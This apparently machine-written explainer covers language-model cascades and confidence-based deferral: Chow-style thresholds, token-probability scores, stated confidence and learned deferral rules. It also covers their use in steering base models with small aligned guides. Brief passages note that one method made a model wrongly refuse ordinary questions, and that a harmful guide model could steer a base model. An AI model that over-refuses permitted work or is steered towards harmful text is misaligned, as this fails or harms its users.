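# Model cascades, confidence-based deferral, and their use in steering a base model towards aligned behaviour

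## Two models, one output: the background

A model cascade combines two or more machine-learning models. A default model handles every input first, and another model takes over only when a condition called the deferral rule is met. The usual rule compares the default model's confidence, a number computed from its output probabilities, with a threshold and defers when the confidence is below it. Cascades of language models have mostly been used to save compute, with a small model answering the easy questions and a large one answering the hard ones.

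Since 2024, researchers have also used the same rule to combine a large model that has not been trained to follow instructions with a small "aligned" model that has. The large model writes the text, and the small model contributes where the large model's confidence is low. This new use raises the question of whether a rule made to detect when a small model needs help can also detect when an untuned model needs an aligned one.

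### Tokens, probabilities and confidence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a next-token distribution, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

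*Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025), a Google Research article, compares a small and a large model's replies to the question "Who is Buzz Aldrin?" The small model's reply begins with "Buzz" and the large one's with "Edwin", his given name, and both replies are correct. As an invented example, suppose a single model gives "Buzz" a probability of 0.45 as the first token, "Edwin" 0.30, "The" 0.15 and "He" 0.10. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so every run starts with "Buzz". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten start with "Edwin". After "Buzz", the distribution for the next token is much narrower, say 0.97 for "Aldrin" and 0.01 for each of three other tokens. The probability of "Buzz" followed by "Aldrin" is then 0.45 × 0.97, or about 0.44.

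The simplest confidence score is the highest probability in the distribution, which is 0.45 at the first position and 0.97 at the second. A rule that defers below 0.5 would hand over the first token but not the second. Entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), uses the probability of every token v. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Here it is 1.78 bits at the first position and 0.24 at the second. The two scores usually move together, but probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 have the same maximum as the first distribution and an entropy of only 1.47 bits. According to Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, the highest probability suits a system graded on how often it picks the correct token, while entropy suits one graded on cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model more heavily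 when it gave less probability to the token that came next.

Either score is useful only to the extent that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 0.45 at a thousand different positions, that token is correct at about 450 of them. If the model is overconfident, a threshold rule leaves many of its mistakes uncorrected.

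However, more than one first word can be correct. In the Aldrin example, the score at the first position is low because two good answers begin with different words, not because the model lacks knowledge about Aldrin. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can abstain from answering, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two grounds for abstaining: ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous if its output is not fixed, or if the model is too simple to capture the pattern. It is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. The first word of a reply is ambiguous in the first sense, and more training data would not change that. A threshold on the highest probability responds only to how widely the probability is spread, so it cannot tell these cases apart.

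### From the reject option to language models

The idea of declining to answer comes from early work on machine reading. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described an optimum rule for rejecting and the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. A rejected character could go to a person or to a second program, and using a second program makes a cascade. Alpaydin and Kaynak (1998), in *Cascading Classifiers*, built one for handwritten digits, in which a fast linear model answered whenever its highest class probability passed a threshold. A slower method, which compares a digit with stored examples, handled the rest. Even at a threshold of 0.99, only 18% of the test digits went to the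 slower method. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, arranged 38 classifiers in a row to find faces in photographs. Their detector used more than 6,000 visual features but computed only ten, on average, for each patch of the image, because the first classifiers rejected most patches as background. An early classifier could reject a patch, but otherwise had to pass it to the next one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied the idea to commercial language models, whose prices could differ by a factor of a hundred.

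The phrase "language model cascade" has a second meaning that is largely unrelated to deferral. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, use it for a probabilistic program whose variables are strings of text, each drawn from a language model. One such program draws a line of reasoning T from a question Q and then an answer A from both, so that p(A, T | Q) = p(A | T, Q) p(T | Q). Another plays Twenty Questions, with one side guessing a concept and the other replying yes or no; it solved 29% of the tasks with the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA. These programs don't need a default model or a confidence threshold. The two meanings are easy to confuse because Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) gave their study of deferral the same main title, and they cite the earlier paper as an example of cascades in language processing.

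### Base models, aligned models and the word "aligned"

A base model has only been pre-trained, which means its developers have adjusted it, over a very large body of text, to give high probability to whatever token comes next. It therefore produces likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a question may not be a helpful answer. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) gives an example from the base model Llama-2-70b, which was given a word problem about an apple cut into eight slices. One girl eats a slice, her sister eats one more than she did, and their brother eats one more than the sister. The total is six slices, but the model answered three and then began to repeat the question.

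Developers make an aligned model by training a base model further. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of its replies as the training signal. Developers must repeat this training for every size of model in every family, and the largest models need a lot of computing. Fei and colleagues cite 11,776 hours on H100 graphics processors for the RLHF stage of one model, Tulu 3 405B. Inference-time alignment is an attempt to avoid this training. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) describes it as using external signals to steer frozen base models, whose parameters stay unchanged.

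"Aligned" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in much writing on AI safety, where it describes systems that act in accordance with human values. Fei and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean primarily the ability to follow instructions, not conformity to human values or norms in the broader sense. Most of their tests are reasoning and knowledge benchmarks recast as instructions. They also include a set of safety prompts, but acknowledge that they have not thoroughly evaluated hallucination, bias or the reconciliation of different people's values.

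A model that carries out every request will carry out harmful ones, but a model can also refuse harmless requests. Fei and colleagues saw the second problem with a rival method, which places a fixed set of example answers before the user's question. The prompt worked well with Llama-2, but it led the base model OLMo to treat ordinary questions as unsafe and to score zero on a set of coin-flip puzzles. A good result on safety prompts is therefore poor evidence of helpfulness, and the reverse is also true. Fei and colleagues' own technique does not require a benign guide, and they warn that someone could steer a large base model with a small one trained to produce harmful text.

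### Capability, speed and behaviour

A second model can improve on the first in three respects, and the familiar two-model systems each aim at a different one.

In a cost-saving cascade, the large model adds capability. Gupta and colleagues give the average cost per input as c₁ + D·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and large models and D is the share of inputs deferred, since a deferred input is run through both models. With costs of 1 and 20 and a deferral rate of 15%, the average is 4, a fifth of the cost of always using the large model. The cascade costs more than the large model alone only when D exceeds 1 − c₁/c₂, here 95%. Chen and colleagues report that their system matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, but that is a best case. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that in a case study in their paper, on one benchmark,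 the system matched GPT-4 at a fifth of its cost. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) observes that the savings shrink further on complex tasks, because small models often fail there and every failure triggers a full run of the large one. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that a cascade can also be more accurate than either of its models, because the small model is sometimes better on particular inputs.

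Speculative decoding makes generation faster without letting the small model affect the content. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them in parallel, using an acceptance test designed so that the output follows the large model's distribution. In the Aldrin example, the simplest version of the test rejects a draft that opens with "Buzz" at its first token because the large model would choose "Edwin", even though the draft was leading to a correct answer.

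The third respect is behaviour. A large base model may have learned everything a good answer requires from its training text and still produce a poor reply, like the one about the apple. The large model still supplies capability in the ordinary sense, but a small aligned model can contribute the manner of answering: working through the steps, keeping to the question, stopping when the answer is complete, or declining when the request is dangerous.

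### The reversal of roles

For this third purpose, the roles in a cost-saving cascade are reversed, so the large base model is the default and the rule calls in the small aligned model. Fei and colleagues' method switches to the aligned model whenever the base model's highest probability falls below a threshold. In most of their tests, the aligned model wrote about one token in ten. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) uses the same trigger, with a default threshold of 0.4, but blends the two models' distributions instead of letting the aligned model write the word alone.

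A cost-saving cascade and an alignment method may call the second model on the same trigger, but a needless call has different consequences in each. In the cascade it wastes money but seldom harms the answer, since the large model is generally better. In the alignment methods, the large model is running anyway and the small one is cheap, so money is a weak reason to limit calls. The stronger reason is that the small model usually has less knowledge, so a needless call can put a worse word into the text. These methods save money on training, but generation costs a little more than with the base model alone.

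In a cost-saving cascade, low confidence should indicate a probable error, whereas in the alignment methods it should indicate a place where an aligned model would have written something different. There is no general reason for the two to coincide. The Aldrin example is a favourable case because the base model has spread its probability over several openings, and a guide can choose among them without any loss of fact. A harmful request may be less favourable. If the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to the first word of a dangerous answer and the threshold is 0.4, the aligned model is not used. The base model may still be perfectly calibrated, since nine out of ten such texts may indeed continue that way. Calibration does not prevent this failure because it measures how well a model's probabilities match the text that people have written, and developers would not want the model to repeat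 much of that text.

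## Deferring a whole answer: how confidence is scored

On some Khan Academy maths assessments, students explain their reasoning to a chatbot, and a language model then judges whether the conversation meets a marking criterion. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) simulated a cascade for this task. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the problem, the criterion and the conversation, and gave a yes-or-no verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence was 77 or more, the verdict stood. Otherwise a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the conversation without seeing Haiku's verdict, and its verdict replaced Haiku's.

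In most cascades of language models, the large model writes a new answer whenever the confidence score is too low. The cascade then discards the small model's whole answer, whereas a token-level rule can keep part of it. Studies of these cascades measure accuracy or text quality rather than safety, and most of the small models in them had already been trained to follow instructions. Their results are therefore about finding wrong answers and give little information about finding unsafe ones.

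### What a deferral costs and what it buys

A cascade's cost, c₁ + D·c₂, depends heavily on the deferral rate D, as Burleigh's prices show. Haiku cost $1.64 per thousand decisions and Opus $9.49. Haiku's confidence fell below the threshold in 7% of cases, so the cascade cost 1.64 + 0.07 × 9.49, or about $2.30 per thousand, which is 76% less than using Opus for everything. A second cascade paired GPT-5.4-nano, at $0.30, with GPT-5.4, at $6.88. Although both models were cheaper than their counterparts in the first cascade, this one cost more, about $3.53, because GPT-5.4-nano deferred 47% of decisions.

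The cost of a cascade depends on how many queries the small model defers, but its accuracy depends on which ones. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, give the example of a small model that costs a fifth as much as the large one. The cascade costs 1.2 times as much as the large model alone if the small model defers everything, and 0.2 times as much if it defers nothing. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that the small model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the large model answers those 70 and 20 more. Deferring any 30 questions costs 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 times as much as using the large model alone. If these are the 30 that the small model got wrong, the cascade gets 90 right. If they are picked at random, it gets about 76 right, and if they are all questions the small model got right, it gets only 70.

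Researchers measure the quality of a score in two main ways. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The deferral curve plots the quality of the cascade's output against the share of queries deferred as the threshold moves. A larger area under this curve means the score picks better queries to defer.

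### Why text is harder to score than a label

When a model chooses from a fixed set of labels, Chow's rule needs only one probability distribution and defers if the highest probability is below the threshold. A written answer comes from a sequence of distributions, one for each token, so a deferral rule has to turn a varying number of distributions into one score. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, also point out that the quality of free text lies on a continuous scale and that a question can have several valid answers, so "correct" and "incorrect" may not be the right categories for the score to predict.

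The most direct extension of Chow's rule uses the probability of the whole answer. Gupta and colleagues call its logarithm Chow-Sum. For a query x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

Chow-Sum = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Each token's log probability is at most 0, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. A long answer can therefore get a low score even if the model was nearly certain of every word. Chow-Average corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, n, but it can overcorrect and defer too many short answers.

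Suppose a small model answers one query with a two-token name and another with a 30-token translation. The table gives scores for both answers, using natural logarithms, and for the same translation with one doubtful token. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Probability of whole answer | Chow-Sum | Chow-Average | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, both tokens at 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.71 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
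| Translation, all 30 tokens at 0.97 | 0.40 | −0.91 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Translation, 29 tokens at 0.97 and one at 0.30 | 0.12 | −2.09 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

If only one of the first two answers can be deferred, Chow-Sum defers the translation and Chow-Average defers the name. The third row shows a separate weakness of averaging. If the doubtful token is a date or a person's name, the translation may be wrong in the one place that matters, yet its average is still much better than that of the two-token answer. A large number of easily predicted tokens, such as articles and word endings, can hide one uncertain fact in the average.

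Gupta and colleagues' alternative, Chow-Quantile, sorts the tokens' log-probabilities from lowest to highest and takes the value a chosen fraction α of the way up as the score. At α = 0, the score is the log-probability of the least probable token, which would single out the doubtful translation. At α = 0.8, most of the tokens' log-probabilities fall below the score, so a low score means the model was unsure almost throughout.

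### How these scores performed

Gupta and colleagues tested the scores on FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models with between 80 million and 11 billion parameters. Their main cascade deferred from the Base size to the Large size. The tasks included classification, question answering, reading comprehension, translation and common-sense reasoning. The researchers treated all of them as text generation, so the model wrote even class labels as strings. The table shows four of their 17 datasets. Each figure is the change in the area under the deferral curve relative to random deferral.

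| Dataset | Sum | Average | Quantile 0 | Quantile 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| WMT (French to English) | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

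No single formula is best on every task, and several do worse than random deferral on some. Chow-Sum is the best of the five on Swahili questions but well below random deferral on TriviaQA. This is partly an effect of answer length, though length also carries some information about quality. Gupta and colleagues found that many of the longest French-to-English translations repeated the same phrase over and over, which makes them good candidates for deferral. A rule that defers long answers catches these, but it also defers many that are fine. The lowest token probability was good at finding repetitions and unknown symbols. The 0.8 quantile tended to defer short translations, because the model's average confidence rose as it got further into a text, and short outputs ended before that rise.

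### Scores learned from examples

Different quantiles reveal different faults, so Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine them with the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the training label is 1 only when the large model is right and the small one is wrong, so the network estimates whether deferral would help rather than whether the small model is confident. For translation, the target is the difference between the two models' scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to a reference translation.

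This learned rule, shown in the last column of the table, was the most consistent method overall, but its gains were uneven. The 15.5% gain on TriviaQA is a rise from about 0.084 to 0.097, because both models answered few of the questions correctly, and Chow-Sum still did better on Swahili questions. Adding the models' internal representations of the text brought the gain to 19.6% on TriviaQA and 12.2% on MNLI. However, some of that information came from the large model's first decoder layer, so the cascade had to run part of the large model before it could decide whether to run the rest.

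FrugalGPT, the earlier system that Chen and colleagues built for commercial models, scores answers with a separate model instead of token probabilities. The scorer is DistilBERT, a compact language model trained to take a query and an answer and output a reliability score between 0 and 1. An optimiser then chooses which models to call, in what order and with what thresholds, within a budget. One test was to classify whether a news headline reported the price of gold as going up, down or neither, or didn't report it. The cascade called a small model, GPT-J, first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. If not, it called J1-Large and accepted a score above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the rest. This was the case study in which the system ran at a fifth of GPT-4's cost, and it was also 1.5% more accurate. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

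A more recent comparison gives less reason to train a scorer. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared nine deferral scores on five benchmarks, using a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to much more expensive ones. It used half of the queries to choose the models and thresholds and the other half to test them. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, averaged over a range of budgets. A simple score based on average token entropy gained 2.8 to 8.2 points, depending on the benchmark. A regression modelled on FrugalGPT's scorer, which predicted correctness from a numerical representation of the prompt and response, gained 2.1 to 6.2. A version trained to predict the difference in correctness between the two models was the best of the nine scores on three benchmarks, where it beat the best untrained score by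 less than a point, and the worst on a fourth.

Bouchard also found little benefit from long chains like FrugalGPT's. Allowing three, four or five models instead of two did not improve average test accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. One reason is overfitting, since a longer chain has more thresholds to tune. But a third model added little even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same data.

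### Agreement in meaning

A trained scorer needs labelled examples and may need retraining whenever a model in the cascade changes. Soiffer and colleagues wanted a score that required neither and also worked with commercial services that hide token probabilities. They send the query to several small models and measure how similar the answers are, either by counting shared words or with a separate model that compares meanings. Each answer's score is its average similarity to the others. If the highest-scoring answer passes the threshold, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, the cascade calls the large model.

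Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C of 0.3, and B and C of 0.4. The average similarity to the other two answers is 0.6 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.35 for C. With a threshold of 0.6 the cascade returns B, and with a threshold of 0.7 it defers.

Soiffer and colleagues compared cascades limited to 40% of the compute of the large model, Llama 3.1-70B. On reading comprehension, the agreement cascade scored 84.3% against the large model's 82.7%. On French-to-English translation, both scored 0.747 on BLEURT. On news summaries, the cascade was slightly behind, at 0.261 against 0.267 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary. However, a cascade with one small model and the best token-probability score reached 82.3%, 0.744 and 0.259 on the three tasks with the same compute. Most of the saving therefore comes from using a cascade at all, and switching from token probabilities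 to agreement adds less.

Agreement did worse on TriviaQA, scoring 75.0% against 77.6% for token probabilities and 80.7% for the large model. Most of the small models were weak at these questions, and answers of one to three tokens gave them many ways to disagree, so their disagreements carried little information. The method also has no protection against several models making the same mistake. Soiffer and colleagues expect it to fail on computer code, where two programs can look alike but only one runs. The reported time savings assume that the small models run in parallel on separate hardware.

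Even a weak model can be useful for comparison. In a simple test on German-to-French translation, Soiffer and colleagues always used the answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model when they did not defer, and used a 0.5-billion-parameter model only to check for agreement. This agreement check gave an area under the deferral curve of 0.631, compared with 0.626 for the best token-probability score and 0.613 for random deferral.

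### Stated confidence

One can also ask the model how sure it is, as Burleigh did in the grading study. According to Burleigh, Anthropic's interface does not provide token probabilities, and OpenAI's turns them off for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. A stated percentage comes in the same reply as the answer and costs almost nothing extra. Burleigh's prompt asked for a short reason, then the verdict, and then the probability that the verdict was correct, so that the model gave its verdict before rating it.

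The study used 1,200 conversations and 2,100 decisions, each of which three human experts had also made. It gave the same decisions to three pairs of models and counted a model's verdict as accurate if it matched the majority of the experts. Burleigh then looked for the threshold that made the cascade cheapest while keeping its Cohen's kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the experts after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

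| Small and large model | AUROC of stated confidence | Distinct values used | Share deferred | Kappa: cascade / large model alone | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.802 / 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.763 / 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.783 / 0.810 | 81% |

Haiku gave low confidence scores to a small group of hard cases. Its kappa was 0.211 on the 139 decisions it deferred, against 0.831 on those it kept. Opus raised kappa on the deferred cases to 0.471, which is still poor, so many of them were hard for the large model too. GPT-5.4-nano was underconfident, and its cascade lost little accuracy but sent almost half of the decisions to the large model.

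Gemini Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence scores across all 2,100 decisions, nearly always close to 100. A threshold can do little with such a narrow range, and no setting brought the cascade within the margin. The cascade still reached a kappa of 0.783, compared with 0.740 for Flash-Lite alone, but an operator who wanted to spend more for higher accuracy had almost no intermediate settings to choose from.

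These results are better than earlier ones. Burleigh cites tests on models up to GPT-4 in which stated confidence always had an AUROC below 0.63, and a large comparison on models of one to eight billion parameters in which scores based on token probabilities outperformed stated confidence. Better models may explain the difference, but so may the task, which consisted of yes-or-no judgements on seven criteria that human experts found fairly easy to agree on. When the three experts disagreed, Haiku's AUROC fell to 0.620. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the majority verdict is itself doubtful in those cases.

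### Choosing the threshold

All of these scores need a threshold, which people usually choose by trying many values on labelled data. The value that looks best may have done well partly by luck. Burleigh checked for this by choosing the threshold on four-fifths of the decisions and testing it on the rest, and found almost no loss. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades of automated graders on six datasets and found thresholds that matched the best single grader at 10% to 59% of its cost. But thresholds chosen on one half of the data matched that grader on the other half only 46% to 64% of the time. Matching the best grader outright is a stricter target than Burleigh's margin of 0.02, which may explain part of the difference.

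The same work gives a useful identity. A cascade and its large model agree on every deferred item, so

cascade accuracy − large-model accuracy = share kept × (small model's accuracy on kept items − large model's accuracy on kept items).

A cascade can beat its large model only if the small model is more accurate on the items it keeps. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always help, because the next model may be no more accurate on the items where the first has low confidence. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a cascade of three judges performed best on several types of error when the first judge deferred 20% to 30% of the items, but on another type every deferral rate tested reduced accuracy.

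*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of candidate answers. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide how large the set must be to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The cascade returns the answer if the set contains only one, and defers if it contains several. At a 95% rate, the small model gives a wrong final answer on at most 5% of all queries, on average, provided that new queries resemble the labelled ones. Because the 5% is a share of all queries, a small model that keeps only 20% of them could be wrong on a quarter of those it keeps. Ordinary thresholds also depend on new queries resembling the labelled ones, and *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that most earlier work tested cascades only on clean data similar to their training data.

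### Training the small model for its place in the cascade

The methods so far leave the small model unchanged and look for better ways to measure its confidence. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024) changes the small model instead. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model for every token it fails to predict, including tokens beyond its ability. In a cascade, this wastes some of the small model's limited capacity, since hard queries will go to the large model anyway.

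Cascade-aware training trains the small model and leaves the large one unchanged. It makes one change to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by skipping any token in a training answer that neither model predicts correctly as its top choice. Other tokens count as usual. Suppose the correct token is "1969", the small model's top choice is "1968" and the large model's is "1969". The small model learns from this token, because the large model's success suggests that it is learnable. If the large model had also chosen "1968", the loss would skip the token.

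Wang and colleagues tested this with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and used average log-probability to decide when to defer. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, accuracy rose by about two percentage points for the same amount of computing. The improvement came from the answers that the small model kept, while accuracy on the deferred ones stayed about the same. The size of the saving is less clear, because Wang and colleagues give it as 50% of the computing at 86% accuracy in one place and 13% at 87% in another. On translation, the small model did better on its own, but the cascade benefited less.

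Rabanser and colleagues act on the confidence more directly, with a loss they call Gatekeeper:

L = α·L_correct + (1 − α)·L_incorrect.

When the small model's top choice is correct, the first term raises that token's probability. When it is wrong, the second term pushes the distribution towards equal probability on every token. In the "1969" example, cascade-aware training would teach the small model the right date, whereas Gatekeeper would train it to have low confidence there, so that the large model supplies the date.

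The weight α sets how much accuracy the small model gives up for better deferral. With a low α, the scores of right and wrong answers separated more clearly and deferral improved, but the small model answered fewer questions correctly. With a high α, it kept its accuracy but deferral improved little. Rabanser and colleagues measured deferral as the share of the gap between random and perfect deferral that the cascade closed. They report that when Gemma 2B deferred to Gemma 7B, the extra training made this share seven times larger on one set of school science questions and ten times larger on another. Since the share cannot exceed 1, the tenfold gain means that the untuned model had closed at most a tenth of the gap. They also tried prompts that told the model to lower its confidence when uncertain, or to answer "N" if it did not know, but neither reliably improved deferral.

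## When low confidence is a good reason to defer

Deferring helps only when the second model would do better on the same input, and by enough to justify the call. The default model's confidence estimates how likely that model is to be wrong, but gives no direct information about the second model. Confidence thresholds still work well in many cascades, so there must be conditions under which a rule can safely ignore how well the second model would do. The experiments on this question measure the accuracy of image classifiers, question-answering models and automated judges. They don't test whether a model behaves safely or how well an untuned model follows instructions.

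### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a rule sees the default model's output, s, and must decide whether to keep it. Let ℓ₁ be the loss from the default model's answer and ℓ₂ the loss from the second model's, where a larger loss means a worse answer. Keeping the answer has an expected loss of E[ℓ₁ | s], the average over all inputs that lead to this output. Deferring has an expected loss of E[ℓ₂ | s] plus c, the price of the call in the same units. The decision on one input doesn't affect any other, so the total is lowest when the rule takes the cheaper option every time. It should defer when

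E[ℓ₁ | s] > E[ℓ₂ | s] + c.

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and c is 0.05, the operator will accept up to 20 calls to prevent one error. An operator with a fixed budget may not have a value of c in mind. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) starts from a limit on the share of inputs deferred and shows that, under mild conditions, each limit corresponds to some value of c. It also shows that a wrong choice about whether to defer an input increases the loss by only the difference between the two sides of the inequality, which is small for borderline inputs.

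The form of the rule depends on the loss. Under 0-1 loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the expected loss is the probability of error. For a calibrated default model this is 1 − m, where m is its highest predicted probability. Writing a₂(s) for the second model's chance of being right, the rule becomes

m < a₂(s) − c.

Chow's rule defers when m < t, with the same threshold t for every input, but the optimal threshold varies with the input. Suppose c is 0.05 and the first model's answer has a confidence of 0.80. If the second model is right 90% of the time on similar inputs, the threshold should be 0.85, and the cascade should defer. If it is right only 70% of the time on them, the threshold should be 0.65, and the cascade should keep the answer.

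Log loss charges a model −log p(y), where y is the correct label or token. If the model's whole distribution is calibrated, its expected log loss is −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is its entropy H(p). The cascade should then defer when

H(p₁) > E[ℓ₂ | s] + c.

Suppose the second model's expected log loss is 1.3 bits and c is 0.3 bits, so the entropy threshold is 1.6 bits. Of the two earlier distributions with a highest probability of 0.45, the cascade would defer on the one with an entropy of 1.78 bits and keep the first model's output for the one with 1.47 bits. A fixed entropy threshold still has the same weakness as Chow's rule, because both treat the second model's expected loss as constant.

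How much a second model can add depends on more than whether the default model is calibrated. If a calibrated default model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on each of a hundred questions, about 60 of those answers are right, and a second model might be able to tell which ones. But if the default model's probabilities were the true probabilities given everything in the input, deferring to a second model could not improve results on average.

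### When the second model can be left out

Chow's rule, which defers when confidence falls below a fixed threshold, is optimal for the problem Chow designed it to solve. In that problem, a rejected character goes to someone who always reads it correctly, so the second loss is zero on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues extend this result to any second model that is equally likely to err on every input.

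The general condition is weaker. A confidence threshold gives the best possible deferral curve if the default model's accuracy ranks the inputs in the same order as its accuracy minus the second model's. Suppose the default is a small model that is right on 90%, 60% and 30% of three kinds of question, and the second is a large model that is right on 95%, 85% and 70%. The large model gets worse as the questions get harder, but its lead grows from 5 to 25 to 40 percentage points, so the least confident answers are still the best ones to defer.

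The condition fails when the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues built a cascade to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained the default model on all the classes, and the larger second model on every picture from the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the other pictures. When that fraction was 100%, a plain confidence threshold did about as well as a rule that compared the two models' confidence. At 4% and 2%, the threshold did clearly worse because it sent the second model blurry or unusual pictures of everything, including many objects that the second model could barely recognise.

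Label noise causes a different failure. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, and trained both models on the resulting data. Neither model did better than chance on those classes. The default model's confidence was low there, so the threshold rule used much of the deferral budget on images that the second model could not classify any better.

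In a third experiment, the training data had up to 500 images of each common class and only 50 of each rare one, while the test data had equal numbers of all classes. The larger model performed better on the rare classes, but the default model's confidence, learned from the skewed data, did not show how large that advantage was.

Comparing both models' confidence would avoid some of these failures, but it requires running the second model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the second model's advantage from the default model's probabilities alone. In the dog experiment, such a network can learn to defer pictures that are probably of dogs, even when the default model can't identify the breed. With noisy labels, it can learn not to defer images with extremely low confidence. These learned rules beat the plain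 threshold in all three settings.

When the researchers trained the second model on 8% of the non-dog pictures, however, its advantage became harder to predict, and one version of the network fitted its training data closely but did poorly on new images. If nothing in the default model's output predicts the second model's errors, the network can at best predict their average rate, which amounts to using a fixed threshold. Bouchard's mixed results with scores trained on the same target are consistent with this explanation.

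The specialist case is the most relevant to alignment, because a small aligned model specialises in how to answer. A threshold on the base model's confidence will also trigger deferral when the base model is unsure about a fact, which is outside that specialty. Comparing the two models' confidence is more practical here than in a cascade meant to save compute, because the small model needs little enough compute to run at every token. But the comparison helps only if the small model's confidence reflects whether its word is better than the base model's, and a high probability does not guarantee that.

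### When both models fail on the same inputs

Besides label noise, two models can fail on the same question because neither has learned the facts needed to answer it. In an invented example with 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, the small model is calibrated. Its confidence is 0.95 on routine questions, 0.60 on multi-step problems and 0.25 on obscure facts, where both models can only guess.

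| Kind of question | Number | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from deferring all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 570 | 582 | 12 |
| Multi-step | 200 | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| Obscure fact | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The small model gets 740 questions right by itself. If 200 deferrals are allowed, Chow's rule uses all of them on the obscure facts, where confidence is lowest, and the cascade still gets about 740 right. Deferring 200 questions at random would get about 754. The expected-loss rule would defer the multi-step problems and get 800. Chow's rule also reaches 800, but only after 400 deferrals, half of which don't increase the number of correct answers.

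Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?* gives a formula for this effect. It builds on the AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. The usual AUROC measures how well the small model's score predicts the small model's own correctness. One can also measure how well the same score predicts the *large* model's correctness. For a two-model cascade, Bouchard proves that

average gain over random deferral = Γ₁ − Γ₂, where Γᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)(AUROCᵢ − ½).

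Here πᵢ is the accuracy of model i, both AUROCs use the small model's score, and the average is over all deferral rates from 0 to 1. A score that reflects only question difficulty raises both terms, and the second cancels part or all of the first.

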